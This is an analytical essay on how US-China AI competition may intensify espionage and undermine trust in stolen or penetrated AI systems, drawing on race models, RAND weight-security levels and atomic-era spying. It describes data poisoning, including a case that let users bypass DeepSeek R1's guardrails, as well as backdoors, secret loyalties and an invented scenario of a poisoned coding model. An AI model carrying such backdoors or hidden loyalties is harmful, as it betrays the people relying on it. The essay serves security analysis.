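# Espionage Races in AI Competition and the Trustworthiness of Stolen or Penetrated AI Systems

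## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Governments treat artificial intelligence as a source of national power, and the United States and China in particular watch each other's progress. In an espionage race, each side spies more on the other in response to both the technology race and the other side's spying. In AI, such a race would threaten the trustworthiness of systems as well as their secrecy, because an intruder who can read a rival's AI system can sometimes change it too. A state that steals a rival's system may also get one that the rival or a third party has tampered with.

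Suppose a defence ministry discovers that a rival's intelligence service spent seven months inside the network where the ministry trains its military AI. Investigators can see from the access logs that the intruders opened files, but they can't tell whether any were changed, partly because the intruders could have edited the logs. So although the ministry can roughly list the secrets it lost, it doesn't know whether the model that picks out missile launchers in its satellite images still picks out all of them. It could keep using the model, or withdraw it and train another, perhaps on the same data the intruders could access.

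### How developers make a model

The ministry's trouble comes from how people build these systems. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the instructions, so an investigator can read them and ask why each line is there. A modern AI model instead learns its behaviour from examples, through a process that the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides into stages.

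Developers first collect text, images and code from across the internet, then clean and filter them. In pre-training, they run this material through a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, recorded as a number called a weight. When the network gets an example wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After billions or trillions of examples, and weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the developers have a "base model". They then fine-tune it by training it further on chosen examples, or by rewarding it for answers that people prefer or that a computer can verify. Next they combine the model with other software, such as filters that block harmful requests and tools for browsing the web, and deploy the resulting system to their own staff or to outside users. Developers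 keep fine-tuning a model in use to avoid repeating the full training, so its weights may change many times for good reasons, which makes an improper change harder to spot.

All this work produces a file of weights, which a spy can steal. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model without spending the hundreds of millions of dollars that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates it costs to develop a leading system from scratch. Developers also keep algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for building or training AI systems more cheaply or better, and an engineer can remember some of them.

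A rival can get some of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), with or without permission. Researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading ones. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it does not directly advance the best models, but it spreads capability quickly.

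The defender's problem is that nobody can read the model file, a very long list of numbers in which an instruction such as "ignore missile launchers" would not appear. In *AI Integrity*, a study of tampering with advanced AI, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write that security tools can flag changes to ordinary code, whereas bad training examples become part of what the model has learned and leave no obvious trace.

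### Spying, stealing and tampering

Espionage is the secret collection of information that another state, or a firm in it, wants to keep from outsiders. Theft in this field nearly always means copying, so the owner still has the weights afterwards, which is one reason the owner may not notice the theft. Sabotage is deliberate damage to something the other side relies on.

British law treats stealing information and sabotaging it as separate offences. Section 1 of the *National Security Act 2023* covers anyone who obtains, copies, records or retains protected information for a purpose prejudicial to the country's safety or interests, and section 2 covers the unauthorised taking of trade secrets. Both require a link to a foreign power. Section 12 covers sabotage, and its definition of "damage" to an asset includes alteration, contamination and reduced reliability, even temporary. The asset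 can be an electronic system or a piece of information. A foreign agent who slipped bad examples into a British military training set would seem to fit that wording well. American law separates theft and sabotage less sharply. The United States Code's *Economic espionage* (2021) section puts downloading, photocopying, altering and destroying a trade secret in a single list of forbidden acts. This is perhaps closer to how intrusions work, since the account that lets someone copy a training file may also let them overwrite it.

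Penetration means unauthorised access by a rival, through a network, an insider or a supplier, whether or not anything changes. The harm to the victim depends on two properties that security engineers keep separate. Under the *confidentiality* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, information is confidential as long as it does not reach unauthorised parties. NIST's *integrity* entry collects many definitions. In one common version, data have integrity if nobody has altered them without authority since they were created, transmitted or stored. Another version requires only that nobody has changed them in an unauthorised *and undetected* manner. The difference matters to the ministry because its staff can repair the changes they have found and worry most about those they have not.

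Confidentiality can fail while integrity holds. Microsoft (2020) found that intruders in the hacking campaign it called Solorigate had used one internal account to view source code in a number of repositories. The account had no permission to modify code, and the company's investigation confirmed that nobody had made changes. Microsoft was reporting on its own network, but its conclusion rests on the account's permissions, which can be checked. SolarWinds, a software supplier hit by the same campaign, fared worse. Redmondmag's *Solorigate Attackers Saw Microsoft Code* (2021) recounts that the attackers used a malicious file inserted in its Orion management software to get at credentials. Customers, including Microsoft, found the tampered product in their own systems. Their trouble began with a failure of integrity in software they had good reason to trust.

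Integrity can also fail when no secret has leaked. One way is data poisoning, which means placing material in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In 2025 a security researcher who goes by Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used those repositories in training its R1 model, and users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. Pliny worked alone and did not need to enter DeepSeek's network, though the effect was modest compared with what a defence ministry fears.

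Comparing R1's weights with the file DeepSeek had saved would have revealed nothing wrong, because the fault came from the training data. Integrity for AI therefore has to cover more than the finished file. Banerjee and Aarne extend it to the training data and the computers that train and run the model. They divide attacks on integrity into model sabotage, which secretly makes a model less capable or less reliable, and model subversion, which secretly makes it serve the attacker. A subverted model may contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input (the trigger) is present. A sufficiently capable subverted model might have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance someone's interests across many situations without a fixed trigger.

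### Whether there is an arms race

An AI arms race, in the sense that matters for espionage, is a competition in which states speed up AI development or military use because they fear a rival's progress. Many people who study the subject dislike the term. The most careful objection is in the defence analyst Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), which argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a missile or a tank. Scharre then applies Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, under which an arms race requires two or more rivals to increase military spending abnormally fast at the same time, by more than 10 percent a year rather than the normal 4 to 5 percent. An outside estimate put US defence research spending on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget. In an interview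 with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 percent and called the US-China contest an "adoption competition".

Military spending on AI has grown fast since Scharre wrote, though it is not clear that this weakens his argument. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That is about 31 percent a year, well above Wallace's threshold if it is applied to that single budget line. But Wallace meant total military spending, and $1.8 billion is a tiny fraction of that.

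The general-purpose argument does not rule out arms races in AI. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018), a commentary from a Washington think tank, started from the same comparison with electricity and concluded that there would be "many AI arms races" instead of one. Others object to how the phrase "arms race" is used in politics. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* treats it as a rhetorical tool to press for more spending, and the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge complains that it turns a driver of economic growth into a zero-sum contest. By contrast, the papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) assume competitive pursuit of very advanced AI, particularly between the United States and China.

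The budget test matters little for espionage. Scharre himself preferred the term "security dilemma", which the political scientist Robert Jervis defined in 1978 as a situation in which many of the steps one state takes to make itself safer leave others less safe. Such a situation is enough to motivate spying, because a government that believes it is falling behind will want to know what its rival has, whatever share of the defence budget goes to AI. In *Policy Roundtable*, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues similarly warned that countries that believe they are racing may skimp on safety, whether or not the belief is right. They thought the arms-race label potentially inappropriate, but reported that nearly 88 percent of participants at their colloquium considered a military AI arms race somewhat or very likely within 15 years.

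### The claim in five premises

The claim that AI competition breeds espionage, and that espionage undermines trust in AI systems, is a chain of five premises.

1. Racing increases spying. As states compete faster over AI, each puts more effort into learning what the other knows.
2. Spying obtains things of value, such as weights, algorithmic secrets or knowledge of how a rival uses its systems.
3. Access often permits alteration. An intruder who can reach a model, its data or its code can frequently change them as well.
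4. Alteration is hard to rule out. After a penetration, the owner cannot easily show that nothing has changed.
5. The resulting doubt changes decisions, for instance about whether to deploy a system, rely on it in a crisis or rebuild it.

Parts of this claim are familiar. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, asserts in *Protecting American Investments in AI* that Russia and China use economic espionage against AI companies and shape their intelligence work to defeat opponents' AI programmes. Banerjee and Aarne give the clearest account of the whole chain in a scenario set in 2028. Chinese operatives trick engineers at an American AI company into giving up their credentials, and study the filters that the company uses to clean its training data. They then flood public code repositories with material that will pass those filters. The company's next coding model writes subtly exploitable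 bugs, but only when it detects signs of American software. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies start using the model daily, and the company's researchers discover the compromise nine months later. By then the model has written nearly all new code, and firms and agencies start rewriting years of work because they cannot tell safe code from poisoned code.

The story is invented, but it illustrates the third premise. The stolen filter design makes the poisoning work, and the operatives never edit a weight. Banerjee and Aarne think attacks that only degrade a model are unlikely at current capability levels, partly because they see no urgent race between the United States and China towards human-level AI. They expect that to change if AI becomes central to weapons.

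An argument that depends on five premises is less likely to hold than it seems. Someone who gives each premise a four in five chance, granted the ones before it, should give the whole argument about a one in three chance. But the problem of trust can arise even if some of the premises are false. Pliny poisoned a model without a race or a break-in. The ministry with intruders in its network has to decide what to do even if they changed nothing, so the fifth premise can hold without any alteration. If racing turned out not to increase spying, the problem would remain but arise less often.

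The premises can also be true to different degrees. How hard it is to rule out interference depends on what records the owner kept and how well the model worked to begin with. AI systems fabricate information and write flawed code without any interference, so a strange answer from the ministry's model could be an ordinary error or a sign of sabotage. As for decisions, officials already rely on these systems. In a survey that Banerjee and Aarne cite, 64 percent of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week, though that figure doesn't show whether doubt would make them stop.

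### Four systems a state might doubt

How much a state can learn about a suspect system depends on how the state obtained it and, above all, on the system's provenance. Provenance is a checkable record of where a model, its data and its code came from and who changed them.

Of the four, a state's own system after a penetration is the best documented. The owner has the training data, earlier saved copies of the weights and the people who built it, but the intruders may have reached the records too.

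The thief of an AI model has its weights and can test them in private for as long as he likes. He probably lacks the full training data and cannot ask the makers what they did. If the owner expected the theft, the copy may be one the owner wanted him to have. The copy also contains anything a third party planted in the original.

A model distilled from a rival's is partly home-made. The state training it chooses the code and computers, and never holds the rival model's weights. But the training depends on the rival model's answers, and a rival who notices the copying can alter them.

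The last case is a system that a state has bought or downloaded from a rival with the rival's consent. If the developer has released the weights openly, the state can run them on its own machines, and the developer cannot recall them. Many other people can examine the same file, which is an advantage over stealing the weights. If the state instead buys access through an online interface, it gets no file to examine. The rival runs the model and can replace it between requests.

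## Why a faster race leads rivals to spy more

States spy on each other even when they aren't racing, but a faster race could lead them to spy more for four reasons. A month's lead is worth more when the prize is large, each side needs to know how far the other has got, growing secrecy cuts off public sources of that information, and people in a hurry guard their secrets badly.

### What a state gains by looking

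Suppose a stolen method saves a state one month of work. If the state is building a new fighter jet, the month barely matters, because a rival that gets its jet first gains only a slight edge. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, use jets and tanks as their example of a race in which losing does little harm. But if the winner of an AI race gained power over everyone else, and two rivals were three weeks apart, the same month could decide the race. The operation costs about as much either way, so an intelligence chief with a fixed budget would move people from jets to AI. This reason for spying depends on how large people believe the prize is. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that the leader in AI would rule the world. Someone who agrees with Scharre that AI resembles electricity would not spend much to save a month.

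Even a state that doesn't want to copy its rival's work needs to know how far the rival has got, so that it can decide how much effort to put into its own program. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

This is harder to judge because AI developers' internal models can be well ahead of the ones they have released. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model how much a firm could gain by exploiting such a gap. Two firms can each develop at any speed from zero to full, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. The firms may settle into "pacing", in which neither goes faster than safety research. But if each sees the other's progress only after a delay, one can run at full speed for the whole delay before the other notices. If safety research advances at half of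 full speed and the delay is six months, the cheating firm gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. A government that suspects its rival of cheating in this way has a strong reason to spy on the rival's laboratories.

Racing also removes easier ways than spying to learn what a rival is doing. Until around 1940, American physicists published important results on nuclear fission in open journals that foreign physicists could read. They started to hide their work when a bomb began to look achievable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that racing is likely to promote secrecy in AI too.

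Each side's spying then gives the other new reasons to spy. When a defence ministry finds a rival's intruders in its network, it will want to know what the rival took and whether the rival is using it. Breaking into the rival's network may be the surest way to find out. The ministry will probably also stop its researchers from publishing, so the rival will have to steal research it could once read openly. Each government will also take the other's spying as a sign that the other is racing. This can happen even if neither side was hostile at the start.

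There is some evidence of this behaviour from simulation games. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes exercises in which players acted out an AI race. The theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in every game. I wouldn't put much weight on this, since a player who steals doesn't risk prison or a diplomatic crisis.

### A model of the race

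*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model that shows how a theft might affect an AI race. Each team has a capability, a number representing its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). These are precautions against AI accidents, not theft. They slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI first. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone.

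A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and write *L* for the leader's advantage in capability. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the laggard must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *L*, so its project would succeed with roughly that probability. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking therefore pays when

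*s* − *L* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the same as *s* > *L*/*e*.

The leader sets its safety at *L*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, because this is the most careful it can be without letting the laggard overtake it. Being less careful would add risk for no gain.

Now let the laggard's spies steal enough to halve a lead of 0.4.

| Enmity | Leader's safety before the theft | Leader's safety after | Chance of disaster before | Chance of disaster after |
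|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% |

With an enmity of 0.2, the theft changes nothing because even the halved lead is large enough for complete safety. In the other two rows, the theft makes a disaster more likely because the leader has to take more risks to stay ahead, but the leader still wins every time.

Armstrong and colleagues also examined how the chance of disaster depends on what the teams know. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, their formulas give a zero chance of disaster if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability. The chance is 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if both know both. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. Teams that know both capabilities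 take risks whenever they are close in capability, which happens more often than both being weak. However, when capability matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know both capabilities than only their own.

This finding applies only loosely to espionage, because public information in the model lets both teams see everything, whereas a spy informs one side and tries to keep the other from noticing.

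### What changes when luck matters

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues changed the model so that a higher score only makes winning more likely, and a number called "decisiveness" sets how much more likely. At a decisiveness of 5, a team whose score is 0.2 higher wins about 73 percent of the time. As decisiveness grows without limit, the higher-scoring team's chance of winning approaches 100 percent, and the leader's safety approaches *L*/*e*, the same as in the older model.

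Luck makes teams less tempted to cut safety, because a team that does so may still lose. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is then safer than private information unless decisiveness is high. In the example they plot, private information becomes safer at a decisiveness of 6. The two papers disagree about information because only one assumes that the better score always wins. Nobody knows how decisive AI development is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is low early in a field, when researchers don't know which ideas will work, and rises as the goal becomes clearer.

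Luck changes the result about theft less. For the case above, with an enmity of 1 and a decisiveness of 5, solving the equations gives a leader's safety of about 0.58 before the theft and 0.48 after it. The chance of disaster rises from about 52 to 58 percent. Halving the lead still does harm, but much less than in the older model, where the chance rose from 60 to 80 percent.

A smaller lead can make a race safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model states that can deploy a technology before they have learned how to control its risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier version as finding that a wider gap between the rivals increases the danger when enmity is high and reduces it when enmity is low. A state far behind a bitter enemy may decide that its only chance is to deploy the technology before it can control the risks, and stolen secrets could give it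 a safer way to compete.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support from human behaviour. Its subjects chose between safe and unsafe development in a game of at least five rounds, and each round after the fifth had a one in five chance of being the last. Falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. Governments have advisers and more to lose, so they may respond differently from individuals in a laboratory game.

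### Whether outsiders should want the spies to fail

The model in *Racing to the Precipice* gives anyone who only wants to avoid a disaster, and doesn't care which side wins, a reason to help prevent AI espionage. Spies shrink the leader's margin, tell each side more about the other, and increase the enmity between them. When enmity is already high, each of these raises the risk of disaster in the model. If the theft in the table's middle row also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.8 to 0.25, and the chance of disaster would rise from 20 to 75 percent.

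One reply is that a leader can take the time to be careful only if it knows it is ahead. If everything were secret and nobody spied, each side would have to assume that the other was at least as far along. Defenders of the argument answer that a state can hide its techniques while showing its achievements. A developer might publish its model's test results but not its training method, so everyone would know the size of the lead without stealing anything. But this works only if rivals believe the published results, and a government that wants to look strong has good reason to exaggerate them.

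Spying seems to add little to enmity when a government already assumes the spies are there. Even allies spy on each other, and much of the outrage when someone catches a spy is for show. The damage seems greater when a government finds a spy it never suspected in a sensitive post. The exposure in 1946 of Alan Nunn May, who had passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, may have hurt the chances of putting nuclear weapons under international control.

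Developers could also remove the motive for spying by publishing everything, but that would let the laggard catch up at once. Keeping spies out can also reduce safety. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find a system's faults, and strict background checks may send good researchers to a less careful competitor.

I find the argument most convincing when the laggard would stay within reasonable limits if left alone. It is weaker if the laggard would otherwise gamble, or if spying only corrects an exaggerated fear. A larger gap, as critics of such models soon pointed out, is that states that fear losing can do things other than build faster, such as attack.

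### If the spies fail

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make attack central to their argument about a race to artificial superintelligence, meaning a system that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who want the United States to win such a race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what a rival would do.

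A rival would see the American AI project as a threat to its survival, especially if the new system could disable its nuclear deterrent. It could try to keep pace by stealing weights and research, or try to stop the project with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres. If the espionage works, the rival keeps up and the United States gains little from racing, but if it fails, the rival has more reason to attack.

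Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons a rival might hold back, and find none of them convincing. The rival might not have noticed how important superintelligence is, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, but a project that large would use too much power, equipment and staff to stay hidden. The rival might also hold back because it expects to win, but that would require a race so close that nobody had time for safety.

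On this account, better security is not always good, because a state that makes its laboratories impossible to rob also takes away its rival's most peaceful way of keeping up. The argument depends on the two assumptions, which Katzke and Futerman openly say they do not defend. A government that thought superintelligence would be only very useful would still have reason to steal it, but little reason to risk a nuclear war over it. Their only evidence about behaviour comes from the simulation games mentioned above, in which the runners-up regularly turned to military conflict.

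### Security takes time

A developer in a hurry has a reason to neglect security as well as safety research, because both slow it down. A 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND sets out how well a developer would need to guard its model weights against different attackers. It lists 38 distinct ways to attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report also defines five security levels. A developer at level 1 can keep out amateurs, one at level 3 can withstand criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, and one at level 5 could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

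The words "top-priority" matter because a race can make a developer's defences inadequate even if the defences themselves don't change. If a foreign intelligence service moves an AI company to the top of its list of targets, protection that was adequate last year may no longer be enough. The developer then has to improve its security just to stay as safe as it was, when it feels least able to spare the time.

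Algorithmic secrets are harder to guard than weights. A company can keep a weights file inside a few data centres, but its methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. RAND's follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, identifies 44 ways to attack these secrets and notes that a spy can pick up some insights from a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

It is hard to say which security level the leading developers have reached in 2026. The speaker in *Security*, a talk from the research group FAR.AI on protecting data centres and weights, says the levels are not publicly stated anywhere. She says some weights are still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expects developers to confine them to data centres. Developers are probably still some way short of Level 5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which turns that level into detailed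 requirements, appeared only in May 2026 and is a first revision. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach the level, covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. There would be little need for such a programme if American companies were already at Level 5. His plan covers malicious modification and sabotage as well as theft.

Stronger security also slows development. Katzke and Futerman warn that cutting computers off from outside networks and watching staff closely would be expensive and might put off the best researchers. They add that gathering everything in one guarded place would make it easier to destroy in a single attack. They do not estimate how long the delay would be. The people drafting the level 5 standard evidently worry about delay, since they call for rules "optimised" for productivity.

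The older model shows roughly how a leader might weigh this. Suppose the lead is 0.4, enmity is 1, and perfect protection would reduce the leader's capability by 0.1. With protection, the lead would certainly be 0.3. Without it, the lead would stay at 0.4 if nobody stole anything and fall to 0.2 if somebody did. Protection is worthwhile only if the leader thinks the chance of theft is above 50%. A company that has never caught a foreign spy could easily assume, wrongly, that the chance is lower.

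### Spying without a race, and spying that calms one

Intelligence services have limited staff and money, so they have to choose targets, and a faster race should lead them to devote more of both to AI developers. They would spy on these companies even without a race, because the companies hold valuable secrets and states have always stolen such secrets from friends as well as enemies. Finding a foreign spy in an AI company is therefore not evidence that the race increased spying.

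Open publication also reduces the need to spy, and sharing can be part of a bargain. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that such a pact can sometimes hold without anyone to enforce it. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty works partly this way, since most states that sign it get help with peaceful nuclear technology. But AI leaders stop publishing as the race tightens, starting with the methods a rival most wants.

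The best objection is that if fear of a rival drives a race, spying that shows the rival to be far behind ought to slow it. The "missile gap" is an example of spying correcting such a fear. In October 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. Photographs from American spy satellites helped correct the mistake by 1961, when the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

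It ended the scare but not the build-up, and the United States had over 1,000 such missiles by 1965, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. They think a race might have been avoidable if the Soviet Union had revealed its weakness credibly and early. They also give an example of information speeding up a race. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed that the two sides were close, and the United States hurried to launch its first satellite within four months. Learning the size of the gap seems to calm a race when the gap is large and speed it up when it is small.

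Satellites can reveal some of a rival's progress in AI. Katzke and Futerman point out that a project to build superintelligence would need huge data centres that a rival could see from space. But a photograph of a data centre does not show how good the model inside it is. Missiles were easier to monitor, because counting them revealed how strong the other side was without revealing how to build one. Katzke and Futerman draw here on Coe and Vaynman, two political scientists who think arms control is rare because monitoring close enough to prove compliance often exposes too much else.

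Fudenberg and Koh suggest having outside evaluators work inside the developers and report on unreleased models. Rivals would then learn of a sprint sooner, which would make pacing easier to sustain. The evidence might not need to be very good. In an illustration by Katzke and Futerman, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11 percent likely to do the same. The payoffs are invented, and a state that cared more about winning would want much better evidence.

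The United States sought reconnaissance photographs during the missile gap scare because it feared losing a race, which is consistent with the premise that racing increases spying. Since the photographs calmed that fear, the case does challenge the assumption that more spying must make a race worse.

### Telling a race effect from ordinary spying

A rise in known intrusions at AI companies would not settle whether racing causes spying, because the number would probably rise even without a race. The companies have grown, their secrets have become more valuable to ordinary criminals, and more investigators are looking for spies.

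Researchers could get better evidence by comparing AI developers with, say, drug companies of similar size and value, with equally good monitoring, to see whether state-backed intrusions grew faster at the AI developers after the competition intensified. If spying on both grew at the same rate, the race would explain little of the increase. Researchers could also check whether spying grew most between close rivals, such as the United States and China, and less between allies, as it should if the race is driving it. In a full espionage race, each side should also spy more after it discovers the other's spying.

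The most direct evidence would be dated orders from intelligence services that made AI a higher priority for their officers and cited a rival's breakthrough as the reason. Such orders would largely settle the question, but governments keep them secret for a long time. The United States did not release its decrypted Soviet cables about spying on the Manhattan Project until 1995, half a century after the bomb.

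## What can be stolen and how much a thief gains

How much a thief gains from spying depends on what the thief already has as well as on what the spy takes. A country can't use stolen model weights without the chips to run them, or a stolen training method without engineers who can apply it.

### Six targets

| Target | What it gives the thief | What else the thief needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A finished model to run, study or fine-tune | Chips to run it, and the code that describes how its layers connect |
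| Algorithmic secrets | Cheaper or better models of its own, including future ones | Chips for training, data, and engineers who can apply the methods |
| Training data | Examples that cost money or expert labour to make | Chips for training and a good training method |
| Chip and data-centre designs | A way to more computing power | Factories, precision tools, suppliers and electricity |
| Model outputs | Some of the model's ability, through distillation | A fairly good model to train, and continued access to the teacher |
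| People | Unwritten know-how and judgement | A project that can use them, and enough trust to let them work on it |

Stealing weights gets the thief one model, whereas stealing algorithmic secrets helps with every model it trains afterwards. Suppose a laggard has a quarter of the leader's computing power, and the leader also has a secret method that halves the computing needed for any given result. The laggard then has, in effect, an eighth of the leader's computing power. Stealing the method raises that to a quarter until the leader finds a better one.

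Much of the text used to train a model comes from the public internet, where a thief could collect it too. The training data worth stealing is what the developer paid for, such as solutions written by experts or records of which answers people preferred. Distillation, which American developers have accused Chinese ones of doing without permission, gives the thief less than the weights would, because the new model learns only from the answers collected from the original. Designs for chips and data centres, which the engineer Linwei Ding took from Google, are the hardest of the six to turn into a working system.

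People carry knowledge that nobody has written down. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on possible lessons from atomic spying for AI policy, gives the example of research "taste", the sense of which problems are worth attempting. Students pick it up over years, partly by watching an adviser's face as they propose ideas, so a spy can't copy it from a server. A state can bring over someone who has this knowledge, but it may not trust a person who has just arrived from the other side. This limited the usefulness of George Koval and Oscar Seborer, two atomic spies who ended up in the Soviet Union. A country can also lose such people to a rival by expelling them. The United States deported the aerospace engineer Qian Xuesen over unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China.

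### How easily a model travels

Weights are unusual among stolen technologies because the thief gets the finished product and can move it very easily. If a model has one trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, nearly all of them weights) and each is stored in one byte, the file is one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A connection that carries a billion bits per second would send it in about 2.2 hours.

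A developer might notice a transfer that fast, so a patient thief would copy the file more slowly. At a hundredth of that speed, copying would take about nine days. The intruders who spent seven months in the defence ministry's network could have taken the whole file at less than half a megabit per second, less than a video call uses. Most states could also run the stolen model. If each AI chip has 100 gigabytes of memory, ten chips would hold the weights, and a few more would provide the extra memory needed to run the model. Serving thousands of analysts at once would take many more chips.

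A jet engine is much harder to copy than a weights file, which a thief can copy exactly on the first try. China has been trying to build its own military engines since Britain sold it engine technology in the 1970s, and Russia helped after the Soviet Union fell. *Powering Proliferation*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the results as mixed. Even with foreign engines and help, Chinese engineers still had to learn to make the parts, and an error of a tenth of a millimetre in the gap around a rotating part can affect how the whole engine works.

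### What the Soviet Union gained from its atomic spies

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union tested a copy on 29 August 1949, after its spies had passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* estimates that less than 0.1 percent of the project's employees were spies.

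The most important thing they stole was the design of the plutonium implosion bomb. A nuclear explosion needs a critical mass, meaning enough fissile material to start a chain reaction. The simplest bomb fires one piece of uranium-235 into another. An implosion bomb instead uses conventional explosives to squeeze a core of plutonium. The critical mass falls with the square of the density, so doubling the density cuts the plutonium needed to a quarter.

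The Soviet Union had particular reason to want the more complicated design. The Western Allies had cornered the world's supply of high-quality uranium ore, and separating enough uranium-235 from poor ore would have been slow and expensive. Poor ore was good enough for making plutonium, but plutonium does not work in the simple design. The stolen drawings therefore let the Soviet Union avoid a shortage that its rivals had created deliberately.

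The spies also supplied methods of separating uranium, plant designs from the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, data on a Canadian reactor, and physical samples, including 162 micrograms of uranium-235 and part of a bomb's trigger. The American government itself released more information in the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that it published five days after bombing Hiroshima. The spies supplied some of the important details that the report left out.

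Soviet scientists could not just build what the stolen drawings showed, because the material might have been FBI disinformation and the project's leaders had reason to believe they would be executed if the first test failed. Receiving the implosion design from two different spies helped, but both could have been passing on the same American mistake. The scientists repeatedly checked the stolen data against their own work and adapted it to their needs. They could do this only because they were already very good. The historian David Holloway stresses that the Soviet Union had strong schools of physics and radiochemistry, and that its prewar research had gone a long way towards establishing the conditions for a chain reaction.

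Historians disagree about how much time the stolen intelligence saved. Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one, which puts the saving at two to three years. Michael Gordin thinks checking the intelligence was so laborious that it may have saved no time at all, though he grants that the Soviets "surely saved much uncertainty". *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* leans towards Holloway because it is usually easier to check a design than to invent one. That seems right, although Holloway's figure is an informed guess that can't be tested.

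Even the reduced uncertainty may have mattered a great deal. In 1948 Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared US intervention. In 1950 he agreed, partly because he believed that Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the Americans. Without stolen designs, the Soviet bomb programme might have had bad luck and taken longer, and the Korean War might then have started later or not at all.

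An AI thief can check some things much faster than the Soviet scientists, who had to build a bomb. He can run a stolen model on test questions and see within days how good it is. Test scores won't show whether someone has planted a flaw in the model, which is harder to find out.

### What the Stasi's records show

The Soviet bomb is only one case, and its outcome depended on a handful of people. East Germany left much broader evidence. The Stasi, its Ministry for State Security, kept a database of the scientific and technical information that its informants sent from the West, which survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) used this database to measure how the spying affected East German industry between 1970 and 1989.

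Glitz and Meyersson (2017) describe the method at length in an earlier draft under the same title. The database holds 189,725 items, each with a date, a source and keywords such as "Microelectronics" or "IBM". They used the keywords to assign items to 16 industries. For each industry, they counted the items that arrived over three years, relative to the industry's output. They then checked whether East Germany caught up with West Germany over the next three years in productivity, meaning how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They allowed for patent applications on both sides, how far behind the industry was at the start, and lasting differences between industries.

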